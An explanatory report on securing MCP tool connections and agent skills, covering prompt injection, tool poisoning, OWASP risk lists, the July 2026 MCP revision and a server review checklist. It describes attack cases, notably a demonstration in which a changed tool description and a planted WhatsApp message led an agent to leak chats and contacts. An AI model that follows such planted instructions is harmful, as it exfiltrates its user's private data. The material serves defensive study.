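# Security and governance of agent skills and tool connections in LLM agent systems

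## How agents use tools and skills

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and allows to read files, run commands or call online services. Agents gain new abilities through two kinds of add-on. Tool connections let an agent take actions such as searching a document store or sending a message. They usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Agent skills are folders of written instructions, often with code, for doing a particular kind of job. Both come from many authors, some unknown to the user, and both work with the access of the person or organisation running the agent. Security and governance concern which add-ons an agent may use, what those add-ons can reach, and who is responsible for allowing them.

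### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model lists the steps of a task, while the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. An agent carries out these steps for the user. Its software sends text to the model, which can respond with a tool call, a structured request that names an action and supplies its inputs. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the software shows to the user, or until the software stops it.

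On each pass, the model receives text in its context window, which has a maximum length counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window contains the developer's standing instructions (known as the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

The model can open a file or contact a server only by sending a request to the surrounding software, which either carries it out or refuses. A rule written in ordinary code will refuse a given type of request every time, even though nobody can guarantee what the model will request.

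### How MCP connects an agent to tools

The official documentation from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes three participants. The host is the application the user runs, such as the coding agent Claude Code or the editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host creates a component called a client to maintain the connection. A server can run locally as a process on the user's own computer, as the standard file-access server does, or remotely on its operator's machines, in which case it communicates over the web.

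The client requests a list of tools from each server. The server replies with each tool's name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for its inputs. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry and makes it available to the model, so text written by an outside author enters the context window before any tool has run. When the model selects a tool, the host intercepts the call, routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. A server can also notify the client during a session that its tools have changed, and the client then typically fetches the new descriptions.

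Most of the security duties fall on the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for controlling connections, enforcing consent and keeping the full conversation, while servers should receive only the context they need and should not have access to one another. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) adds that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and that users should see a tool's inputs before they go to the server. Both documents word these limits and checks as "should", and the protocol mandates no particular way of asking the user. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), likewise treats secure default behaviour as something that implementers have to enforce. Two products that support MCP can therefore differ widely in what they do before acting, so buyers can infer little about a product's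 safety from its MCP support.

### What a skill contains and when it loads

Anthropic also created the skill format, described it in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and then released it as an open standard in December 2025. Many other agent products have since adopted it, according to the standard's website, Agent Skills.

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only that a skill be a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a metadata header, which must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. After the header come instructions in ordinary language, which can take any format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables.

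An optional header field lists pre-approved tools that the skill may use, but it is experimental and support varies between products. The header has no field for the files or network addresses a skill may reach. Proposed permission manifests would fill this gap. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". The official validation tool checks the header and the naming rules, but not whether the instructions are safe to follow.

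Agents load skills in stages to save space in the context window:

1. At startup the host loads the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each.
2. When the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it loads the full SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens.
3. Scripts, reference documents and other files come in only when the task requires them.

An agent with twenty skills therefore starts with about 2,000 tokens of metadata, whereas loading every instruction file could take up to 100,000. However, anyone who judges a skill by its description sees only a very small part of what the agent may later read or run. Anthropic gives the example of a PDF skill that includes a script for extracting form fields. The agent can run the script without loading its code into the context window, so unless someone inspected the folder beforehand, the code runs without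 a person or the model having read it.

*How to add skills support to your agent*, the official Agent Skills guide for developers, recommends exempting skill folders from the prompts that ask users to approve file access, since constant dialogs would disrupt the work. It also recommends protecting skill instructions from deletion when the host shortens a long conversation. Both measures make loaded skills more dependable, but they also increase the harm a bad skill could do. For example, a hostile instruction would also be protected from deletion for the rest of the session.

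Researchers use a more abstract definition. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research on skills, define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R):

- C is the applicability condition. It takes the agent's current observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits the situation, 0 if it does not.
- π is the policy, which maps observations and the history so far to the next action, or to another skill. It can consist of written instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture.
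- T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded.
- R is the reusable interface: a name, parameters and return values through which an agent or another program can call the skill.

In this account, a tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making inside it. A plan serves one session, and a memory records what happened, whereas a skill stores a way of acting for repeated use. A SKILL.md folder fits the definition of a skill only loosely. Its description serves as C, but the model has to judge whether the skill is relevant. Its instructions and scripts supply π. The format has no field for T, so the model judges when the job is over unless the author writes a stopping rule into the instructions. It also has no fields for parameters or return values. These gaps also affect testing. Jiang and colleagues list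 the input and output schema as what to verify in a tool, but for a skill they list the correctness and safety of the outcome, which is far harder to check in advance.

### One task through both layers

Suppose an analyst asks an agent on her laptop to post a summary of the quarterly reports to the finance team's chat channel. She has connected the agent to two MCP servers, a local one that reads files and a remote one that the chat company runs. A colleague has written a skill for the job, with instructions, a style guide and a script that extracts figures from the reports.

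When the session opens, the host starts the file server on the laptop under the analyst's user account, contacts the chat company's server, and collects a list of tools from each. It also finds the skill and loads its header. The context window now contains the agent vendor's system prompt, tool descriptions written by two server developers, the skill's name and description written by the colleague, and the analyst's request.

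The model matches the request to the skill's description and calls the host's built-in file reader to open SKILL.md. The host reads the file on the laptop, using its own access to the analyst's files, and adds the colleague's instructions to the context.

Following those instructions, the model calls the file server once for each report. The server runs an outside developer's code on the laptop and can open any file the analyst's account can open, unless someone has restricted it to one folder. The text of the reports, written by several departments and perhaps an external auditor, also enters the model's context.

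The next step in the instructions is to run the colleague's script. The host runs it on the laptop through its command-line tool, with the agent's permissions. No MCP server is involved, and only the script's output goes back to the model.

The model, which usually runs on its provider's machines, then loads the style guide, writes the digest and calls the chat tool with the text and the channel name. A well-designed host shows the analyst the message and waits for her approval. The chat company's code, running on the company's own machines, posts the message using an access token that the analyst granted when she connected her account.

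At least five parties supplied text or code for this small task, and almost all the access came from the analyst. The skill had no permissions of its own. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that agents run a skill's code with the agent's permissions. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, notes in the June draft of its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) that a compromised skill therefore gains all the agent's credentials. The colleague's script needed only a folder of reports, but without a sandbox to restrict it, it could also have read passwords and keys stored elsewhere on the laptop.

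Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do the "consent gap". In their account, one approval gives a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. Some hosts narrow the gap by requiring new approval before each command.

Tool connections also inherit access, though a token can limit them to one service. The analyst's chat token, for example, gives no access to her files. But a token can still grant considerable authority within its service. Security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025) describes a case in which an attacker with a stolen authorisation code is able to use an outside service as the victim.

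### How far the two layers separate

The tool layer consists of the connections, credentials and descriptions an agent uses to reach its tools. The behaviour layer consists of the skills and similar instruction files that determine how the agent uses those tools.

| | Tool layer (MCP) | Behaviour layer (skills) |
|---|---|---|
| What it defines | The actions available and the inputs each one accepts | How to combine actions to complete a kind of task |
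| Who writes it | Software developers, often at the company whose service the tool reaches | Anyone who can write instructions: colleagues, vendors, strangers, sometimes an agent |
| How it is distributed | As a program to install, or as a remote service that its operator can change | As a folder, through a registry, a code repository, an administrator or a colleague |
| When it is checked | At connection, when the list of tools changes, and at each call if the host asks for approval | Before installation if someone reads the files, and at loading if the host applies a trust check |

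Liu and colleagues compared MCP servers and skills with older kinds of add-on. They rated both newer kinds as having full ability to execute code and minimal vetting, whereas browser extensions run in a sandbox and undergo moderate vetting. They rated autonomy as variable for MCP servers and high for skills.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of ten skill risks, reached version 1.0 on 17 August, according to the security vendor Mend.io's post *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*. The list's March text distinguishes MCP, "how the model talks to tools", from the list's own subject, "what those tools actually do". The analyst's digest shows a problem with the second description. The chat company's code determines what the chat tool does, which is to post a message, and no skill can alter that code. The colleague's skill determined what to post, where, and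 after which steps.

In the same text, OWASP gives a fuller definition that fits much better, in which MCP tools define the available resources and actions, and skills define how to use them in sequence. An organisation that took the slogan literally might review the skill to learn what the chat tool does and not examine the server. The slogan is accurate only for scripts inside a skill, because the skill's author wrote the code that performs the action.

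Even the better definition describes a division of labour between skills and tools that nothing technical enforces. Tool descriptions also influence an agent's behaviour, because they cover when to use a tool as well as what it does. MCP servers can also supply prompts, which are reusable templates for conversations with the model. A company that reviews skills for hostile instructions, but not tool descriptions, has checked only some of the outside instructions its agents receive.

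Skills can also take actions, as tools do. The script in the example ran through the host's command line, so a company that logs and filters only Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic would have no record of it. Some products put the skill catalogue inside a tool description, and the model loads a skill by calling a special tool. The Agent Skills developer guide endorses this design. An interest group in the MCP project has noted that skill metadata may interact with the annotations that describe a tool's behaviour.

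Some agent products install plugins, which are packages that can contain both skills and MCP server settings, so a single approval can admit both. An organisation keeping an inventory therefore has to open each plugin and record its parts separately. Jiang and colleagues group MCP servers and skill registries under one pattern, marketplace distribution, and identify malicious packages as its main risk.

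### Prompt injection

In the example, the model received text from the analyst, the agent's vendor, two server developers, a colleague and the people who wrote the reports. Only some of them had the authority to give it instructions. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were a legitimate instruction.

A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and the same learned process turns all of it into the next output. By contrast, a program can send a database its command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data as a command. Hosts label passages by origin, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over the contents of a file. Both measures help, but the model learned to follow them from examples and may not follow them when the wording or circumstances differ from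 those covered in training.

Ignoring every instruction in a file would not work either, because the analyst wants the model to follow the style guide, which is a file. Similarly, when a user asks the model to fix the problems listed in a document, the list becomes a set of instructions. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user intended, and the model often cannot determine either from the text alone.

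Jiang and colleagues compare the model's context window to an execution environment whose only sandbox is the line between instructions to follow and text to process, and they call that line permeable. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, takes a compatible view in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which lists failures to distinguish input from instructions separately from failures to validate input. A report can pass validation as a well-formed document and still contain a sentence that redirects the model.

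Suppose one of the quarterly reports contained a sentence telling AI agents to retrieve material from an unrelated file. If the model complied, confidential text could appear in the finance channel even though the skill, both servers and the access token were genuine. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from a malicious skill, and an especially dangerous one because checking the skill doesn't prevent it. Restricting the file server to the reports folder would prevent the agent from reading the other file. Showing the analyst the finished message before posting it would give her a chance to stop it.

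A malicious skill can steer the model more easily because the host presents the skill's text as guidance to follow, so even loading one to inspect it is risky. Jiang and colleagues point out that reading instructions is safely separate from acting on them only if the host blocks tool use during loading and requires separate approval for it. Skills in a code repository raise the same concern, and the Agent Skills guide advises developers to load them only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

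Combining add-ons increases the exposure. MCP's maintainers wrote in March on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was part of the host. MCP makes it easier to create the other conditions for a leak, because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. The maintainers concluded that risk depends on the session as a whole. A reviewer could approve the analyst's file server, chat server and skill separately without considering what an instruction planted in a report by a stranger could do when all three run together.

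## Securing the connections to tools

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server's operator can put text into the model's context and often gains some access to the user's accounts or computer. Before approving the connection, a reviewer needs to know who runs the server, what credentials it will hold, what its tool descriptions contain and whether its code is sound. These answers can go out of date because the operator of a remote server can change the server without the user installing anything.

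### The OWASP MCP Top 10

OWASP's *MCP Top 10* lists the main risks of tool connections. It is separate from OWASP's list for skills and is still a beta in pilot testing, so its entries may change. They fall into four groups, although OWASP numbers them without grouping them:

| Group | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and permissions | MCP01 Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure | Developers write passwords or long-lived tokens into code, or leave them in logs and model memory. Anyone who finds one can use the connected system. |
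| | MCP02 Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep | Temporary or loosely defined permissions grow over time, until the agent can do far more than its task requires. |
| | MCP07 Insufficient Authentication & Authorization | A server, tool or agent fails to check who is calling or what the caller may do. |
| | MCP10 Context Injection & Over-Sharing | Tasks, users or agents share stored context, and confidential information from one reaches another. |
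| Hostile content | MCP03 Tool Poisoning | An attacker tampers with a tool or its output so that misleading text steers the model. |
| | MCP06 Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads | The model follows instructions that someone planted in material it reads, such as a document or a scanned image. |
| Flawed or compromised server software | MCP04 Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering | An attacker alters a package that the server depends on, which changes the agent's behaviour or opens a hidden way in. |
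| | MCP05 Command Injection & Execution | An agent builds a system command from unchecked input, and the input changes what the command does. |
| Missing oversight | MCP08 Lack of Audit and Telemetry | Nobody keeps full records of tool calls, so investigators cannot establish what an agent did. |
| | MCP09 Shadow MCP Servers | Staff run servers without approval, often with default passwords and wide access. |

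One incident can involve several entries. A poisoned description does more damage when the agent holds a token with wide permissions, and the damage is harder to trace without logs. A reviewer can check for most of these problems before connecting a server. Nobody submits shadow servers for review, however, so finding them requires an inventory.

### Tool descriptions that mislead or change

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company, which sells security software for agents, reported that products from Anthropic, OpenAI and others were susceptible. Six days later it published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which is still a useful test case for security controls.

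The researchers connected an agent to a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that they controlled. The second server offered a trivial tool with a harmless description. After the user had approved the tool and the server had started a second time, the tool's description changed to include instructions about using WhatsApp. The next message the agent sent went to the researchers' number and included the chat history the agent had already loaded.

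The attack worked without the agent ever calling the trivial tool, because the host had placed the tool's description in the same context as the WhatsApp tools. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, since the agent had legitimate access to the messages. A sandbox around the hostile server would not have helped either, because the server's code did nothing harmful.

The user had to confirm the outgoing message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name and did not show the whole message at once. A dialog with the real recipient and the full text would have given the user a fair chance to refuse. The user also had no warning that the tool's description had changed. Invariant Labs found that some hosts showed descriptions at installation but did not notify users of later changes.

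In a second experiment, Invariant Labs left out the hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions for the agent. The agent read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder to get working, and the researchers suggested that training may lead models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, descriptions should be reviewed especially carefully. Invariant Labs showed that these attacks could work on a 2025 product but did not measure how often they succeed.

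MCP's current rules still allow a tool's description to change after approval. They recommend, but do not require, that servers notify subscribed clients when their tools change, so an operator who wants to hide a change can choose not to send the notification.

A host can detect changes to a tool's description or input schema without the operator's help. It stores the approved versions, compares every new tool list with them, and withholds any altered tool until someone approves it. This form of pinning cannot detect when a remote operator changes the code behind a tool but not its description, so the agent's credentials also need tight limits.

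Reviewers can also see a different list of tools from the one users get, because the specification allows servers to vary the list by the caller's permissions, though not by connection. An administrator who reviews the analyst's chat server should therefore fetch the list with the analyst's level of access as well as her own.

### Servers that misuse their own authority

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose an MCP server reads a company's staff database through one account that can open every record. An employee asks an agent for a colleague's salary, and the server runs the query without checking whether the employee is allowed to see it. The database accepts the query because the server's account is valid. The server should check the employee's permissions on each call, or use an account with no more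 access than the employee has.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack through a proxy server that connects many clients to one outside service under a single identity. After a user approves the proxy once, the service may remember the approval and skip its consent page the next time. An attacker who registers a new client with the proxy can use that earlier approval to access the user's account.

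This happens because the service has a record of the user's approval of the proxy but not of the clients behind it. The proxy must therefore keep its own record of which clients each user has approved. It must ask for consent before sending the user to the outside service, and return the result only to the exact address the client registered.

Access tokens can cause similar trouble. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token meant for another service. If the server calls a further service, it must obtain a separate token rather than forward the one it received. Forwarding tokens can bypass limits on use and make requests appear in the second service's logs to come from someone else.

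A token's scopes, the permissions attached to it, determine how much a thief could do with it. MCP's guidance recommends starting with minimal scopes and adding more when an operation needs them. But if a server does not specify which scopes it needs at the start, the same guidance directs clients to request every scope the server lists. The user and the authorisation service must then narrow the request. Reviewers should check the consent screen that users will see, since the documentation may describe narrower permissions.

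### What the July 2026 revision changed

The current Model Context Protocol specification was released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Several of its changes reduce risks in OWASP's list, mostly those involving credentials and permissions. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the full list of changes.

The revision removed protocol sessions. Under the previous version, a remote server could issue a session identifier that the client sent with every later request, and an attacker who stole it could try to take over the session. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so there is no session identifier to steal. Many servers still have to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They do so by giving the model a handle, an identifier that it passes back later.

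An attacker who obtains or guesses a handle can reach another user's data if the server does not check who owns the handle. Under MCP's guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The model can also see the handle, so a prompt injection might cause the model to disclose it.

The revision also restricts when a server can request input from the user, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. The server can now do so only in response to a call from the client, which then repeats the call with the answer attached. This prevents requests at unrelated moments, although a hostile server can still send a misleading request during a call.

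A new issuer check addresses mix-up attacks. When a user grants access, an authorisation server handles the login and sends the client a code, which the client exchanges for a token. An MCP client may use many authorisation servers over time, and an attacker who controls one may be able to trick the client into handing over a code from a legitimate server. Before exchanging a code, clients must now check that the issuer named in the response matches the one they recorded at the start. They must also store credentials separately for each issuer and never reuse them with another.

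Clients must make this comparison only when the response names an issuer, and authorisation servers "should" include the name but don't have to. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the rule explains that not every authorisation server sends it. The official security guidance acknowledges that the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves the name out. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate, a future version will expect clients to reject responses without the name. Until then, buyers should ask whether their authorisation server sends it.

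Three features are now deprecated, which means that they still work but new products should not adopt them:

- Roots lets a client inform a server which folders are relevant. Its replacements include tool inputs and server configuration. Dropping it leaves one less feature to review, but only a sandbox or file permissions can restrict the folders a local server opens.
- Sampling lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. Dropping it closes a route by which a server could send its own prompts to the model.
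- Logging lets a server send log messages to the client. For remote servers, the suggested replacement is OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. The revision also documents how to trace one call from the host through the server and beyond, which helps with OWASP's audit risk if the organisation collects and keeps the records.

All three will keep working for at least twelve months from the release, so Sampling can still be misused on hosts that support it. Administrators should turn Sampling off unless they need it.

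The extensions framework moves optional features out of the core protocol. The client and server each declare which extensions they support, so a host can leave out those it does not want. MCP Apps, for example, lets a server supply small interactive pages for the host to display. To limit what a hostile page can do, the host runs the page templates in a sandbox and can review them in advance, and actions started from a page go through the same consent process as other tool calls. Extensions have their own version numbers, though, so approving a server for one version of MCP does not determine which version of an extension it uses.

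A smaller change requires remote requests to state the operation and the tool's name in a header. Companies that route agent traffic through a gateway can use this header to log or block a single tool without reading the whole message, which helps with scope creep and missing records. Developers have to keep passwords and personal data out of any extra headers, which intermediaries can read.

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. That is true of handles, since every server that uses them now needs its own ownership check. Adoption will also take time. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described support as still rolling out across Anthropic's products on release day. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warned in November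 that older servers may not have kept up. Reviewers should therefore ask which version of the specification a product supports.

### Why authorisation does not make a description honest

Authorisation checks establish which client is calling, which server a token is for and what the token permits. They do not examine the instructions in a tool description. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attack would have worked even if both servers had used valid tokens, because the agent misused access that the user had properly granted.

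Tool annotations are optional labels that a server uses to describe its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) warned on the project's blog in March that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the maintainers found that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Where an organisation needs a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing.

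Signed certificates would have a similar limit. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) proposed AttestMCP, an extension that requires servers to prove their identity and their right to use particular MCP features. They acknowledge that a server with valid credentials could still supply malicious content. Somebody still has to read the descriptions, and the host has to limit what the agent can do in case the reader misses something.

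### What surveys and experiments have found

securityhorror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) reports that BlueRock, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, scanned more than 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers in early 2026. BlueRock found 36.7% potentially open to server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server fetch an address of the outsider's choosing. The address may be on a private network that the outsider could not otherwise reach, and on some cloud systems the request can return credentials. The figure is often quoted, and CloudSEK, another vendor, repeats it but calls the servers simply "vulnerable". That overstates the finding, because a scan for possible exposure does not show that an attacker could obtain anything valuable from each server.

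Microsoft disputed the seriousness of one such case in its MarkItDown server. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* quotes the company as saying that a user would have to deliberately use the feature in an unintended way. This defence is weaker for software that agents operate, because planted text could lead an agent to supply the address without the user intending it.

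BlueRock's scan predates the July revision, which would not fix the flaw. MCP's guidance on request forgery covers addresses that clients and authorisation servers fetch during login and registration, but a server that fetches documents needs its own restrictions on where it may connect.

Checking individual findings can sharply reduce the number of vulnerabilities. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser, working for the security vendor Trend Micro, used AI to search more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories for vulnerabilities. Only 4.1% of those the AI identified were exploitable. This does not contradict BlueRock's figure, which is a share of servers rather than of suspected flaws. But the low rate is a good reason to ask how many of any survey's findings a person has confirmed.

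CloudSEK cites an analysis of 2,614 MCP implementations, which found that 82% used file operations prone to letting callers reach files outside the intended folder, and 67% used functions associated with code injection. These implementations are not necessarily vulnerable, because developers can use such functions safely if they check the inputs. CloudSEK also cites tests by the security company Knostic, which checked 119 exposed servers by hand and found that every one revealed its tools without a login. Those servers were open to the internet, so they do not represent private ones. Revealing a list of tools is also less serious than letting strangers run them.

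Even official MCP servers can be insecure. Akamai, which sells security services, reviewed about 300 of them and found vulnerabilities in the servers for three widely used projects: Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba RDS.

Automated checks of tool descriptions can raise many false alarms. Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* examined 33 local servers and reviewed 27 warnings from pattern matching, of which only six were genuine security concerns. All eight prompt injection warnings came from ordinary instructions about which tool to call first. A good description often has to instruct the model, so a simple scanner struggles to separate useful guidance from an attack.

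These surveys examined server code, tool definitions or public exposure. They did not test whether servers comply with the July specification.

In April 2026, researchers at OX Security, another vendor, warned of a flaw in MCP itself, saying that the way it runs system commands could let attackers take over as many as 200,000 servers. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). The figure is an estimate of how many servers are exposed, which OX Security described as having "a vulnerable MCP implementation", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

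Hosts must be able to execute commands, because starting a local server requires running one. MCP's current guidance makes hosts responsible for managing the resulting risk. A host that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command and get approval before running it, and should run the server in a sandbox.

Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much MCP contributes to successful attacks. They ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 of them adapted from existing tests, on agents that used five MCP servers. For comparison, they gave agents equivalent tools through direct function calls. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. The gap was widest for attacks that used one server to influence the use of another, which succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it.

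It is not clear why the gap is so large. The tools and the hostile text were the same in both conditions, and a model does not normally see how its host transmits a tool call. Some of the difference may come from how the test software presented the text. The results within MCP are easier to interpret. When one server was compromised, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time if it was the agent's only server and 78.3% of the time if the agent had five servers. Attacks through Sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time.

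Maloyan and Namiot also measured what it costs to keep servers apart:

| Rule for passing data between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

User approval halved the attacks with modest drawbacks, but the test assumed that users read each request carefully. People who see many prompts may stop doing so. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation lowered the attack rate only to 47.2%.

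The paper reports that AttestMCP cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. For cross-server attacks, the rate was 8.7%, the same as under a complete ban on transfers, even though the paper describes user approval as AttestMCP's default. The full protection may therefore prevent many more tasks from being completed than the default would.

The study analysed MCP's first specification, from 2024. The deprecation of Sampling will eventually remove one of the routes the study tested. The cross-server risk remains because the July revision does not isolate servers from one another in the model's context. However, the study's percentages are not a reliable guide to how current models would behave.

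### An acceptance check for one server

The reviewer should use a test account without real data and record the result of each step:

1. Identify who publishes and operates the server. If it runs locally, read the exact start command and confine the server to the folders and network addresses it needs.
2. Record which MCP version and extensions the server and host use. Turn off Sampling unless the task requires it, and ask whether the authorisation server names itself in its responses.
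3. Inspect the consent screen and reject permissions that the task does not need. Confirm that the server refuses a token meant for another service and never forwards the client's token.
4. Sign in as two users with different permissions. Refuse the server if one user can reach the other's records, including by presenting the other's handle.
5. Read every tool description and input schema with the intended user's level of access. Save a copy, and confirm that the host withholds a changed tool until someone approves it.
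6. List the other tools that will run in the same session. MCP's maintainers, following Willison, warn against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. If the new server completes that combination, use separate sessions or require approval before anything leaves.
7. Make one call that sends or deletes something. The host should show the full inputs and the real recipient, and refusing the call should stop it.
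8. Find that call in a log that the server's operator cannot alter, then revoke the token and check that the next call fails. Name the person who will do this if something goes wrong.

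## Classifying the risks of skills

A reviewer can save an MCP server's list of tools and compare it with later versions. A skill is harder to examine because it can combine written instructions, scripts, outside documents and software from several authors. OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10 sorts the resulting risks into ten entries, AST01 to AST10. Vendors already use these labels in scanner findings and product descriptions, so anyone judging a company's controls needs to know what each entry covers. OWASP also uses "AST10" as an abbreviation for the whole list, which is easy to confuse with the tenth entry.

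### Versions and severity ratings

Version 1.0 dates from 17 August 2026, but older text with the same version number still circulates. OWASP (2026) labelled the project's March text "Version 1.0 (2026 Edition)", then numbered its June draft 0.5. Checking AST05 is the quickest way to identify an old copy.

In the March and June texts, AST05 was Unsafe Deserialization. Deserialization turns the text of a file into data a program can use, and an unsafe parser may run code hidden in the file while reading it. In version 1.0, AST05 is Untrusted External Instructions, which covers skills with instructions for the agent to read a document outside the skill package.

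The parsing risk now appears to belong to AST04. Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* says that entry covers headers that the agent's software parses before the user does anything, and OWASP's *AST06 — Weak Isolation* refers readers to AST04 for deserialization. The new AST05 deserves its own entry more than the old one did, because an agent's developers can fix unsafe parsing for all their users by switching to a safe parser, but no software update can make an outside document trustworthy.

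The June draft rated AST01 and AST02 critical, AST03 to AST06 high, and the rest medium. According to Adversa AI, a security vendor that helped review version 1.0, OWASP is now withholding ratings until it releases version 1 of AIVSS, its scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents. Adversa AI gave the end of 2026 as the expected date.

Some sources still show the old ratings from the draft. *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (Ankerholz, 2026) printed them alongside the new AST05 eleven days after the release. They also appear on OWASP's web pages for AST06 and AST10, which are marked as last updated in March. A company that finds "AST01, critical" in a vendor's report should ask where the rating came from. The numbering follows a skill's path from its author to its users, so it doesn't show which risks to prioritize.

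The list has Incubator status, which OWASP gives to early-stage projects, and Adversa AI reported in August that a revision was in progress. Companies with products to sell have helped write the list. Adversa AI contributed a study of scanners, and the project's leaders include the chief technology officer of Air Security, whose demonstration of an attack through external references is part of the list's evidence, according to Adversa AI. These interests are a reason to check the evidence behind an entry before buying a product to address it.

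### The ten entries

The table follows the four groups in version 1.0's own risk map, as Adversa AI describes it.

| Group | Entry | Weakness | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing and registry trust | AST01 Malicious Skills | An author publishes a skill that is meant to cause harm through its code, its instructions or both. | Require signed skills from verified publishers, and test what a skill does before installing it. |
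| | AST02 Supply Chain Compromise | An attacker reaches users through a weak registry, a stolen publisher account or a package that the skill installs. | Check provenance, and pin the skill and every package it depends on. |
| | AST04 Insecure Metadata | Nobody has verified the name, author, permissions or risk level that a skill declares. | Compare the declarations with the skill's behaviour in a sandbox. |
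| Execution boundaries | AST03 Over-Privileged Skills | A skill can use more files, accounts or commands than its job requires. | Give each skill its own limited credentials, and enforce the limits while it runs. |
| | AST05 Untrusted External Instructions | A skill tells the agent to follow an outside document that can change. | Copy the document into the reviewed package, or check its hash at every load. |
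| | AST06 Weak Isolation | A skill runs with the agent's full access because the sandbox is missing, optional or off. | Make a sandbox the default, and document any exception. |
| Lifecycle governance | AST07 Update Drift | An installed skill misses security fixes, or takes in a harmful update automatically. | Pin the skill by hash, and have a person approve each update. |
| | AST08 Poor Scanning | Scanners designed for code miss harmful instructions in ordinary language. | Combine several kinds of test, and treat the results as advice. |
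| | AST09 No Governance | Nobody knows which skills are installed, who approved them or how to withdraw them. | Keep an inventory, an approval process and a way to revoke skills. |
| Reuse | AST10 Cross-Platform Reuse | A skill loses warnings or restrictions when someone moves it to another agent product. | Review the skill again on the new product. |

Most of these weaknesses have counterparts in ordinary software, but skills change how they work. For example, a malicious software package has to contain harmful code, while a malicious skill (AST01) can tell the agent in a few sentences which file to take and where to send it, and the agent works out the commands. As with MCP servers, proof of the publisher's identity does not make a skill's contents safe, but signing makes it easier to block other skills from the same publisher.

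Supply chain risks (AST02) extend beyond the skill's own folder. *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that one skill can depend on packages from several package managers, the programs that download and install software components. Installing the skill may run all of these programs on the user's computer, using a list of packages the user never read. A reviewer who checks only the skill's files could miss a hostile package that one of its dependencies brings in. OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* adds that configuration files, which once only stored settings, can now cause code to run.

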